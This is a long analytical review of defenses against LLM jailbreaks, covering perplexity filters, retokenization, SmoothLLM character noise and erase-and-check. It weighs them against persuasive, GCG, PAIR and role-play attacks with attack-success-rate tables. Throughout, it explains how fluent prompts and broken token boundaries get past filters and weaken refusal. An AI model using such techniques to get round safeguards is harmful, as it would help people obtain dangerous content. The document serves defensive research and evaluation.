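The persuasive prompts fall below a threshold of 1,000 and are easier to predict than the nearly plain requests in the fourth row, probably because they are longer and each sentence helps predict the next. A threshold low enough to flag them would also flag most plain requests and a great deal of ordinary writing. These are summary figures, so a few persuasive prompts with an odd phrase may score much higher, but no threshold could separate the group as a whole from normal prose.

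Zeng and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tested defenses on their PAPs. They left out perplexity filters because the prompts were coherent and had low perplexity. That was reasonable, but it means they did not measure how many PAPs such a filter would block.

Direct measurements exist for other fluent attacks. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo on AdvBench requests with and without a perplexity filter. AutoDAN-Turbo searches for combinations of jailbreak strategies. The table gives the attack success rates, with the filtered rate after the arrow.

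| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 96% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 12% | 31% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4% → 0% | 32% → 32% | 60% → 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 42% | 64% → 64% |

The perplexity filter did at least as well as every other defense in the comparison against GCG, but no better than any of them against AutoDAN-Turbo. Lin and colleagues write that the filter completely fails against PAIR, which is fair for the three open models, but on GPT-3.5 it stopped a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks. In a separate benchmark, Robey found a larger drop in PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5, from 71% to 17%, while the rate on Vicuna stayed at 69%. This fits the earlier evidence that the PAIR prompts that work on GPT-3.5 often contain unusual text.

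An attacker can avoid at least some of that text. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts against the filtered model, its success rate rose from 42% to 46% on GPT-3.5 and returned to 98% on Vicuna, its rate without the defense. Because a language model writes PAIR's prompts, PAIR avoided the difficult tradeoff between natural and effective text that GCG had to make.

The filter did very little harm to legitimate use in these experiments. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by less than one percentage point on every model, whereas the Maryland filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts. A higher threshold might explain the difference, or the test instructions may have been tidier than AlpacaEval's.

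### Retokenization and the idea behind it

Jain and colleagues retokenized prompts by altering byte-pair encoding (BPE), which most tokenizers use. To build a vocabulary, BPE starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges the pair into a new token. It repeats the search and merge thousands of times and records each merge as a rule. To tokenize new text, it splits the text into characters and applies the rules in the order they were recorded.

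Standard BPE always splits the same text into the same tokens, known as its canonical tokenization. BPE-dropout makes tokenization random by skipping each possible merge with probability $p$. At $p=0$ the result is the canonical tokenization, and at $p=1$ the text stays in single characters or bytes. Values in between produce a mixture of fragments that varies from run to run.

Jain and colleagues expected retokenization to disrupt GCG because the attack may depend on the particular combination of tokens its search selected. Splitting some of those tokens gives the model a sequence that the search never tested. Retokenization should affect ordinary text less, because the model's training data contains many misspellings and broken words, which also split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces.

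### Results of retokenization

Jain and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 on Vicuna, Guanaco and Falcon, and averaged the results of four runs because the token splits are random. A rate of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded with and without a GCG suffix.

| Model | Dropout rate | With suffix | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 79% | 6% |
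| Vicuna | 0.4 | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 0 | 95% | 31% |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 52% | 33% |
| Falcon | 0 | 70% | 78% |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 78% | 73% |

Retokenization weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but the attack still succeeded on about half of the requests. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the suffix itself. Retokenization reduced this effect from 73 percentage points to 41 on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. Paraphrasing the prompt was far more effective on Vicuna, reducing the attack's success rate to 5%.

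On Falcon, the attack's success rate rose by eight points, although Jain and colleagues describe it as unchanged. Falcon complied with 78% of the plain requests, more than it did with the original suffix attached, so the suffix seems to have interfered slightly. Breaking it up may only have removed that interference, so the rise does not show that the suffix grew stronger. Falcon refused too rarely to be a useful test of any defense that relies on the model to refuse once the suffix stops working.

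Jain and colleagues also tried suffixes made up of single characters, which dropout can't divide further. Against the retokenized models, these did little or no better than the original suffixes, and on Vicuna they did no better than using no suffix. But this is a weak test, because the search for these suffixes did not use dropout.

The quality of ordinary answers also declined. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Vicuna's score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

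### How token boundaries affect refusal

Surprisingly, retokenization almost doubled the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix on Vicuna, from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues report that such requests generally succeeded more often as more merges were dropped. They read the answers to check for coherence, so the increase is probably not just a judge mistaking nonsense for compliance. They concluded that safety training might teach models to refuse requests in their usual tokenization without fully teaching them to refuse the same requests when the words are split in unusual ways.

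Later studies support the idea that a prompt's meaning largely survives retokenization, for which five points on one small model would be thin evidence. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) gave models randomly tokenized versions of 20 standard tests. Instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance, and up to 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. Stronger models generally kept more of their performance. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found that refusal is less robust, because models sometimes answered a harmful request in an unusual tokenization after refusing the same text in its canonical one.

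Training data may explain the difference. A model learns to refuse from a much smaller and cleaner collection of text than the one it learns to read from. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately broken or disguised words and found none. Their detector reliably recognized heavily altered prompts but missed many lightly altered ones. Companies may also train on different private data.

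Li and colleagues also compared three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and refuse harm. They measured how strongly each preferred to begin its reply with a refusal rather than an agreement. The preference was weak in the original models and 3.5 to 9 times as strong in the trained ones. Breaking up words in a harmful request often reversed this preference. About half of the replies that began with agreement for this reason went on to include harmful content.

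Small models, at least, often fail to understand these fragments. When Li and colleagues asked five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to identify 20 broken-up words, the models recovered between 30% and 60% of them. A longer prompt gives more context than a single word, but models may sometimes fail to refuse a request because they don't recognize it.

If missing examples cause the problem, adding them to the training data should help. Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that models would learn to refuse retokenized requests too. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that this kind of training made a small Llama model more accurate on unusual tokenizations, though only in language tasks unrelated to refusal.

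Refusal has proved harder to repair. Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of their models, many of them on broken-up harmful requests. Direct preference optimization gave no consistent protection. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusal lowered the attack's success rate on three of the five models, but those models also began to refuse harmless requests. For example, training reduced the share of attacked requests that Google's Gemma model complied with from 14% to 1.5%, but increased the share of a set of harmless questions it refused from 6% to 67%. Li and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters, so more extensive training might do better.

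Letting a model reason before it answers may be more promising. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 5.5% of 200 attacked requests with its reasoning mode off and 1.5% with it on. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reconstructs the meaning of the broken words before deciding whether to refuse. The difference is eight requests, too few to support a general conclusion.

These findings also complicate the case for character noise. SmoothLLM's random changes alter the tokens in the harmful request itself, which the model still has to refuse. The effect must be small for the GCG attacks whose success rate SmoothLLM reduced to below 1%. It could matter more for a persuasive prompt, because noise might weaken the model's tendency to refuse while leaving the argument readable. However, Zeng and colleagues found that retokenization made persuasive prompts less successful, especially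 on Llama 2, which is the opposite of what the same reasoning would predict.

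## The 2024 test of surface defenses on persuasive prompts

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested retokenization and SmoothLLM's character noise on the same persuasive prompts, which makes their experiment the most direct evidence of how well surface defenses work against persuasion. Character noise stopped few of the attacks. Retokenization stopped most of them on Llama 2 but far fewer on GPT-4, for reasons that are still uncertain.

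### A search with up to 400 attempts per request

Zeng and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4 write 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 uses that OpenAI prohibited. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 then rewrote each request 20 times with each of the 40 techniques, producing 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests, but for some kinds of harm, more than 60% of the rewrites based on logical appeal or authority endorsement succeeded. Rewrites based on threats succeeded less often.

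Three annotators checked 240 of the rewrites and found that 93% applied the intended technique. No single form of role-play or invented scene appeared in more than 10% of them. These prompts are therefore a better test of persuasion than PAIR's, which often rely on such scenes.

For the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a second rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked in the survey. They used it to rewrite 50 AdvBench requests, a subset from which Chao and colleagues had removed duplicates. For each request, the program tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the GPT-4 judge gave an answer the top score of 5. A full pass through the 40 techniques counted as one trial, and the program ran at most ten trials per request.

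So many attempts give the attacker a large advantage. If each rewrite had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 400 attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^{400}.$$

This reaches 92% when $p$ is only about 0.6%. The survey suggests that the best techniques succeeded much more often than that on GPT-3.5, and real requests vary in difficulty. Still, the 92% ASR in this experiment measures what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a typical persuasive prompt may succeed far less often.

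### Results with each defense

Zeng and colleagues applied the defenses to the prompts this search had produced. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes a new search against the defended models. When a defense worked, the attacker apparently couldn't move on to another technique, so the results probably overstate how well the defenses protect against an attacker who keeps trying.

The 2024 test ran SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and changed up to 20% of the characters, four times the level that Robey and colleagues consider manageable for ordinary use. At 20%, the smoking argument might begin "Sm%king inZre7ses yo4r rKsk oq l!ng ca9cer." The test also included token dropping, which randomly deletes about 30% of a prompt's tokens in each of 20 copies and checks how the replies change. Retokenization used Jain and colleagues' settings. The table gives the attack success rates.

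| Defense | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Random insertions | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Random swaps | 92% | 76% | 80% |
| Random patches | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Token dropping | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% |

The peer-reviewed version of Zeng and colleagues' paper, published in August 2024, has the same figures. Zeng and colleagues conclude that defenses become less effective as models become more capable, possibly because advanced models understand context better. The retokenization results fit this pattern, but the character-noise results do not, because noise had no measured effect on Llama 2, the weakest of the three models, and some effect on both GPT models.

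### How much 50 requests can show

The test used 50 requests, so each accounts for two percentage points. When swaps reduced the ASR on GPT-4 from 92% to 80%, the attack succeeded on six fewer requests. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are roughly 81% to 97% and 67% to 89%, which overlap considerably. The results for insertions, swaps and patches on GPT-4 differ by two to six points, or one to three requests, which is too few to rank the three kinds of noise.

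A paired comparison would be misleading here, even though both rows use the same requests and pairing normally detects smaller effects than separate intervals can. The prompts had been selected for success, and the models' outputs were partly random, so a prompt that had worked once could fail when resent unchanged. Chance could therefore lower the ASR but hardly raise it. Measuring this effect would have required resending the original prompts without a defense, and Zeng and colleagues report no such test.

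The Llama 2 results may be especially sensitive to this problem. The attack had succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama 2 after three trials, so 12 of the 46 eventual successes came only after at least 120 failed rewrites. Only four successes came that late on GPT-3.5 and two on GPT-4. A prompt that works after so many failures may be more likely to have succeeded by luck than one that works early. Retokenization also appeared to work best on the models with more late successes.

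### What the noise results measured

The scoring raises another doubt about the noise results. Zeng and colleagues checked replies before and after adding noise by searching for stock refusal phrases, as the SmoothLLM paper does for GCG. If Llama 2 replied that it couldn't understand the message, this check could count the reply as a successful attack, although the GPT-4 judge would give it a low score.

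The appendix does not specify whether the GPT-4 judge also scored the answers that got through SmoothLLM. Llama 2's three identical results suggest that the judge may not have. If it had, Llama 2 would have had to give top-scoring harmful answers on 46 requests under each kind of noise, even with up to a fifth of the characters changed, yet fail to do so on 34 of those 46 when the defense only split up the words. More likely, noise rarely made Llama 2 refuse, whether or not it understood the prompt.

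Zeng and colleagues also report no results for optimized suffixes against the same surface defenses, character noise and retokenization. They tested GCG, which generates such suffixes, against changes to the system prompt and against summarizers. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 16% to Llama 2 and none to GPT-4, so only GPT-3.5 had enough successful attacks for a useful comparison.

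The contrast between gibberish and persuasion therefore comes from comparing separate papers. On GPT-3.5, Robey and colleagues reduced the ASR of GCG suffixes from 28.7% to below 1%, while Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts still succeeded on 76% to 88% of requests. The experiments used different prompts, noise levels and numbers of attempts, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that the type of attack probably matters too.

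### Why retokenization worked on Llama 2

The fall from 92% to 24% on Llama 2 is the main counterexample to the claim that surface defenses do little against persuasion. The small sample cannot explain the fall, because the 95% interval for the lower rate runs from about 14% to 37%, well below 92%. Some of the fall may be due to selected prompts failing by chance, but the defense itself could have worked in two very different ways.

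The perturbation may have weakened the persuasion, in which case Llama 2 still recognized the harmful request but refused because the fragmented argument no longer influenced it. Alternatively, Llama 2 may have lost track of the request and given a vague or confused answer. The judge counted every score below 5 as a failed attack, so the attack success rate treats such an answer the same as a refusal.

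Zeng and colleagues suggest that retokenization protected the GPT models less because they understand altered text better than Llama 2 does. This fits the order of the results but does not settle the question, because a more capable model should be less affected by retokenization under either explanation. A model that can reconstruct broken words will recover both the request and the argument for it.

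Two other findings favor the loss-of-comprehension explanation, though neither is decisive. The small models that Li and colleagues tested often failed to recognize isolated broken-up words. In Jain and colleagues' tests, retokenization made Vicuna refuse plain harmful requests slightly less often, whereas the weakened-persuasion explanation holds only if Llama 2 refuses more often. But a model may handle broken-up words differently when they appear in a long argument.

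GPT-4 seems to have understood most of the altered text. Retokenization lowered its score on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversational answers out of 10, only from 8.97 to 8.75. Zeng and colleagues also show GPT-4 still answering a retokenized persuasive prompt in detail. They don't report an MT-Bench result for Llama 2, the model for which a loss of comprehension matters most.

The GPT-4 example also has spaces inside words, such as "y o u" for "you", which suggests that the defense changed more than token boundaries. OpenAI's interface takes text and tokenizes it itself, so inserting spaces was probably the only way to force different tokens. If so, the GPT results measure how well those models process words with spaces in them, which is not quite a test of the defense that Jain and colleagues studied.

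### Low success without better refusal

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a later study of persuasion in Indian languages, shows how a low attack success rate can hide different kinds of behavior. The study used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful questions with six of Zeng and colleagues' techniques, translated the rewrites into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and sent each one once to five open models. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scored replies from 1 to 5, but here a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

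The average ASR across the models was 72% in Hindi and 59% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues caution that the lower rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect the models' poor command of those languages, since short or incoherent replies are less likely to count as harmful. They also score refusals separately from partial help, a distinction missing from Zeng and colleagues' published rates. The table compares two models that behaved very differently. Nanda is a version of Llama 3 trained mainly on Hindi and English.

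| Model and language | Harmful answer (4 or 5) | Partial help (3) | Cautious reply (2) | Refusal (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi | 71.6% | 8.2% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Punjabi | 65.1% | 24.6% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Nanda 10B, Hindi | 68.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| Nanda 10B, Punjabi | 23.2% | 6.9% | 14.8% | 55.0% |

Llama 3.1 refused far less often in Punjabi than in Hindi, but its ASR was still lower in Punjabi because more of its answers were partial. This is what one would expect from a model that is weaker in Punjabi. Nanda's ASR was much lower in Punjabi mainly because it refused more often. It may have identified the requests as harmful, or it may have been more likely to refuse text that it could only partly interpret.

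Mondal and colleagues also give both interpretations. In the main text, they attribute low rates in some languages to poor proficiency, but in the appendix they suggest that models may be better at refusing or detecting unsafe prompts in Punjabi. Their results support the first interpretation for Llama 3.1 but not clearly for Nanda.

A more direct test used Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. Instructing the model to reply in English raised the attack success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. The paper doesn't name the model, but the lower figure and its breakdown by technique match the results for Gemma 3 4B. Since the prompts were still in Punjabi, the model must have understood many of the requests it had failed to answer harmfully before, so its difficulty was at least partly in writing Punjabi.

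That difficulty cannot explain Llama 2's results, because its retokenized prompts were in English and it could presumably reply in ordinary English. The more limited similarity between the studies is that an answer can fail to meet the judge's standard for harm even though the model has not recognized or refused the request.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could test whether retokenization weakens persuasion or makes prompts harder to understand by also retokenizing persuasive requests for harmless information. These requests should match the harmful ones in length, vocabulary and technique, and the model should answer all of them correctly before retokenization. If Llama 2 then failed to answer the harmless requests correctly about as often as the harmful attacks failed, lost comprehension would be the better explanation. If it still answered the harmless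 requests correctly but refused more of the harmful ones, retokenization would have affected refusal or persuasion more than comprehension.

The experimenter would also need to sort the failed attacks into refusals, partial answers and confused replies, as Mondal and colleagues did. To check whether the model had understood each altered request, the experimenter could ask it to restate the request in a separate conversation. They could also resend the original prompts several times to see how many fail without any defense.

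If retokenization increased refusals, it might have done so by disrupting wording that made the harmful request harder to recognize, rather than by weakening the argument for complying. Testing rewrites that keep this wording but omit the argument would help to separate the two effects.

### The Claude models

Zeng and colleagues left Claude 1 (their name for an early version of Claude Instant) and Claude 2 out of the defense test because both already resisted persuasion. The persuasive attack had an ASR of 0% on both over three trials, so all 6,000 attempts on each model failed. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to each model, while GCG succeeded on none to Claude 1 and 4% to Claude 2.

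Zero successes out of 50 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The rewriting model was trained only on prompts that worked on GPT-3.5, so persuasive prompts designed for Claude might have worked better. But the same method was highly effective on Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the contrast with Claude is hard to dismiss.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person compares candidate answers, may explain why their persuasive prompts failed to get harmful answers from Claude 2, but they did not test this. Handwritten prompts that set up an invented scene, which are also fluent, did get harmful answers from Claude 2 in 376 of 3,850 attempts.

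### Persuasion on more recent models

Zeng and colleagues tested five models, all from 2023, and told OpenAI and Meta about the attack before publishing it. Later studies show that persuasion can still work, but its success varies greatly between models and experiments.

In Mondal and colleagues' study, the average ASR across the four Indian languages was 78% on Qwen3 8B, 74% on Gemma 3 4B, 70% on Sarvam-M, 69% on Llama 3.1 8B and 39% on Nanda. These rates are for single attempts, so they do not depend on the long searches that Zeng and colleagues allowed. The judge slightly overcounted successful attacks. On a sample of 400 replies, it counted 73% as successful, compared with 67% for human annotators.

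Some of this success had little to do with persuasion. Llama 3.1 complied with more than 60% of the plain harmful questions in Marathi and Punjabi, compared with 27% in English. Persuasive rewriting raised the average ASR across the four Indian languages by 11 percentage points on Llama 3.1, 32 on Gemma 3 and 39 on Qwen3. Even these increases combine the effects of giving reasons and rewording the request.

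Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found similar variation with their rewrites based on Cialdini's principles. The ASR was 72% on Vicuna, 66% on a DeepSeek model, 46% on Llama 3 and about 30% on both Gemma and Phi-4. It was 28% on Llama 2, far below the 92% that Zeng and colleagues reached with a different method and judge, so no single figure describes how easily a given model is persuaded.

Zeng and colleagues did not test persuasion over several messages. *Automating Deception* (2025) reports that earlier turns in a conversation increased GPT-4o's vulnerability by an average of 12 percentage points, and that the GPT-5 series showed a similar pattern. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks with a conversation history succeeded on only 0.2% of illegal requests and no offensive ones.

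Franco (2026) reports the largest recent test in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. He sent one persuasive rewrite of each of 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. He counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The table also gives results for a tree search, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises its prompts based on the target's answers.

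| Model | Persuasion, all requests | Persuasion, only requests that drew a reply | Tree search, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 3.07% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 0.69% | 5.02% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 9.50% | 8.75% |

A single persuasive prompt worked almost as often as a tree search on Fable 5.1, but far less often on the other two models. The difference remains when Franco leaves out empty replies, so Fable 5's tendency not to answer does not fully explain its low rate. Rates also varied by subject. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 15.7% of persuasive prompts about criminal and economic harm but only 1.0% of those about privacy.

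It is less certain that the newer Fable model is more easily persuaded. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which could have raised its ASR if that model wrote better attacks. He argues that the change should also have affected the tree search, and in one place he describes the gap between the two Fable models there as zero once empty replies are excluded, but his table shows 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. He has not repeated the Fable 5 test with the newer attacking model, and he claims only that the direction of the difference is reliable.

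These rates are lower than Zeng and colleagues' 92%, but Franco allowed one attempt per request, while Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 400. Franco's definition of persuasion also includes role-play and hypotheticals, and his requests cover topics from malware to copyright and medical advice. The results can't show whether Anthropic's models have become more or less resistant since Claude 2. Franco tested the models without SmoothLLM or retokenization, so the results also don't show how much either defense would reduce the remaining successes.

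## A 2026 audit of what each defense assumes

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested surface defenses on a newer set of models in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 preprint. For each defense, they identified the condition it needs to work, predicted the results they would see if a jailbreak in ordinary language broke that condition, and checked the prediction.

The six models have 14 to 35 billion parameters and come from Google, DeepSeek, Microsoft, IBM, the Allen Institute and Alibaba. Anyone can download and run them without the moderation that companies add to their online services. The attacks were 100 jailbreak prompts, which the researchers wrote themselves or collected from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. A version of Llama Guard judged the replies.

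The audit contains 13,800 records, but 6,000 of them concern attacks spread over several messages. Many of the others repeat the same prompt on the same model with a different setting. The results without a defense come from 600 replies, one for each prompt on each model.

### Predictions that were easy to meet

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters will break the adversarial suffix. Pratap and colleagues predicted that if an attack works through its meaning, SmoothLLM would leave the attack success rate at or above its undefended level. They also predicted that a perplexity filter would almost never flag such an attack, and that a defense that deletes text from the end of a prompt would do equally badly however much it deleted. They say they finalized these predictions before looking at the results.

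This method can explain a failure as well as record it, and an operator could use it to judge a defense before installing it. But the prediction about SmoothLLM was bound to come true for four of the six models, because they resisted all 100 prompts without any defense, and an ASR of zero cannot fall.

### What counts as a semantic jailbreak

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic if it is fluent text with ordinary perplexity and has no compact part whose removal would neutralize it.

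A persuasive prompt can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a model refused the harmless request "Please list five reasons to quit smoking" but complied when "My doctor recommends this exercise to all her patients" came before it. The combined prompt would be fluent and would persuade by expert endorsement, but deleting the first sentence would neutralize it, so it would not count as semantic. A perplexity filter would still miss it, and swapping a few letters would leave the endorsement readable. Whether the persuasion is in one sentence or throughout the prompt therefore matters mainly for defenses that delete text.

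Role-play jailbreaks can also depend heavily on small parts. *JailbreakLens* (2024), which presents a tool for analyzing jailbreak prompts, calls deleting a component the most straightforward way to test what it contributes. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), removing a character's name or a single sentence made widely effective role-play prompts less successful. The effect can vary between models. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025) reports that removing one component lowered the attack success rate on every model tested, while removing another raised it on GPT-4o. The same prompt could therefore count as a semantic attack on one model but not on another.

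In these experiments, the prompts mostly weakened rather than stopped working, so the results do not refute the definition. They do show that each prompt needs to be tested against it. Pratap and colleagues removed text only from the end of their prompts, so their results can't rule out a decisive sentence near the beginning.

### Erase-and-check

The defense that deletes text comes from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter, a program that classifies text as harmful or harmless, on the whole prompt. It then removes one token from the end, two tokens, and so on up to a limit of $d$, and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter finds any version harmful, the defense blocks the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix $S$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of the shortened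 versions is exactly $P$. The defense must therefore catch the attack whenever the filter recognizes the plain request:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EC}(P+S)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(P)\right].$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the filter finds a text harmful, $\mathrm{EC}$ is 1 if erase-and-check blocks the prompt, and the averages are over a set of harmful requests. The guarantee holds for any suffix within the limit and doesn't assume that the suffix is fragile, but its strength depends on how well the filter recognizes harmful text. Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues guaranteed detection of 92% of AdvBench requests. A small classifier trained for the task recognized all 120 test requests.

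A slower version tries removing each run of up to $d$ tokens, wherever it occurs. This would cover the doctor example if $d$ were at least the length of the added sentence, because one deletion leaves the plain request. It would not cover a persuasive rewrite that replaces the request's own words, because deleting tokens can't restore the original wording. The filter might still recognize the rewrite as harmful, but that would be due to its ability to interpret the prompt rather than the deletions.

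### Results for each model

The table gives the ASR for each model with no defense and with four of the defenses. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of a prompt's tokens, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven reconstructed copies. Another defense, which rewrites prompts while keeping their meaning, did not lower the average either.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter | Self-denoised smoothing |
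|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% | 28% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 10.7% |

### No detections by the perplexity filter

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Those records cover only 100 distinct prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds. The repeats add no evidence about the detection rate, because a prompt's perplexity under a fixed reference model doesn't depend on which model answers it, and a prompt below the lowest threshold is also below the other four. Zero detections in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 4%.

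Pratap and colleagues also did not run optimized suffixes through the same detector, so they did not rule out that the detector never works. Their result is still believable because it agrees with the low perplexity that other researchers measured for fluent attacks.

If the detector never fired, the ASR figures in the same column should match those without a defense, but Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11% and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%. A second rule, based on token ratios, filtered out 803 records. This may explain Phi-4's fall, but it can't explain Gemma's rise, because blocking attacks can't make more of them succeed.

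Erase-and-check has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues designed it to either block a prompt or let it through unchanged, yet DeepSeek's ASR rose from 0% to 11%. If the two conditions were otherwise identical, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the text that reached the model or the model's settings. Pratap and colleagues count 11 cases out of 30 in which a defense raised a model's ASR, but five of the 11 involve these two defenses, which should not be able to raise it.

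### The same success rate at every erasure depth

The audit ran erase-and-check at three depths, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average). Kumar and colleagues had tested limits of up to 30 tokens, on harmless prompts that averaged fewer than 15. The mean ASR at each depth was 13.2%, or 79 jailbreaks in 600 conversations.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no contiguous part of these prompts carries the attack. They reason that a role-play prompt sets up its scene at the start, so the scene remains when the ending is removed. That may be true, but it is surprising that the ASR is identical at three depths when the models' replies vary from run to run. Perhaps the program generated each reply once, from the full prompt, and reused it at every depth. In that case, a constant ASR would reveal little about where in the prompt the attack lies.

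The scoring is also questionable. In 1,517 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version counted as safe, and in the other 283, every version counted as unsafe. Pratap and colleagues count 91 jailbreaks among those 283 as misses. But if "unsafe" refers to the filter's verdict, the original rule would have blocked all 91, because it blocks a prompt when the filter flags even one version. The misses would then be the 146 jailbreaks in which the filter flagged nothing at any depth, and the ASR would be about 8%.

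### The rise under character noise

SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters in each. Granite's ASR fell from 56% to 49%, a change that could easily be due to chance, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%. Many of these attacks still worked on both models despite the character noise. Robey and colleagues had used SmoothLLM to cut the success of GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%.

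Pratap and colleagues attribute Phi-4's rise to the noise itself. They suggest that misspellings preserve the attack's meaning but disturb the wording the model learned to refuse, which could make a model comply if it was already close to doing so. This fits evidence from Jain and colleagues and from Li and colleagues that unusual token boundaries can weaken refusal. If the explanation is right, more noise should raise Phi-4's ASR further, but the audit tested only one noise level.

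The evidence for any real rise is thin. The reported p-value is about 0.03, without a correction for the study's 30 comparisons. Each prompt also ran only once without a defense, although a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four smaller models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received at least two different verdicts among refusal, partial help and compliance. An ASR wouldn't necessarily swing by 20 points, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, but a single run is still a weak baseline for a model like Phi-4.

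The vote could also have contributed, since it makes a prompt that usually works succeed even more often. If ties count as harmless, a vote over ten unaltered copies could raise an ASR of 24% to about 30% at most. The other eight points would have to come from noise, chance or differences between the runs. Sending ten unaltered copies of each prompt to Phi-4 would have measured the effect of the vote directly.

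### Choosing a model or choosing a defense

Most of the safety in the audit came from the models. Without any defense, 520 of the 600 attacks failed, and all 80 successes were on Phi-4 and Granite. The best defense on average, self-denoised smoothing, lowered the mean attack success rate by only 2.7 percentage points.

The average understates what a defense can do because it includes four models that had no room for improvement. Self-denoised smoothing cut Granite's ASR from 56% to 28%, a drop unlikely to be chance, but Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36% under the same defense. An operator would have to test a defense on the model they want to protect.

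Pratap and colleagues conclude that a resistant model with no defense is safer than a vulnerable one with any of the defenses they tried. The figures support this for these prompts. The lowest ASR with any defense was 11% on Phi-4 and 28% on Granite, while the other four models had an ASR of zero with no defense.

The advantage may be smaller against other attacks. Many of the prompts were already public, so developers could have used them in safety training. When the attacker spread a request over four messages, DeepSeek gave harmful answers in 75.7% of conversations. The audit also did not measure how often each model refuses harmless requests, and a model that refuses too readily would do well on this test.

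### How far the results apply to persuasion

The prompts are mostly role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenes. Pratap and colleagues also list paraphrases, citing Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts as an example, but they don't report how many prompts of each type they used or give separate results. A role-play prompt can work by changing who is supposed to be speaking, without offering any reason to comply, so its success doesn't show that arguments or appeals to authority would work on the same model.

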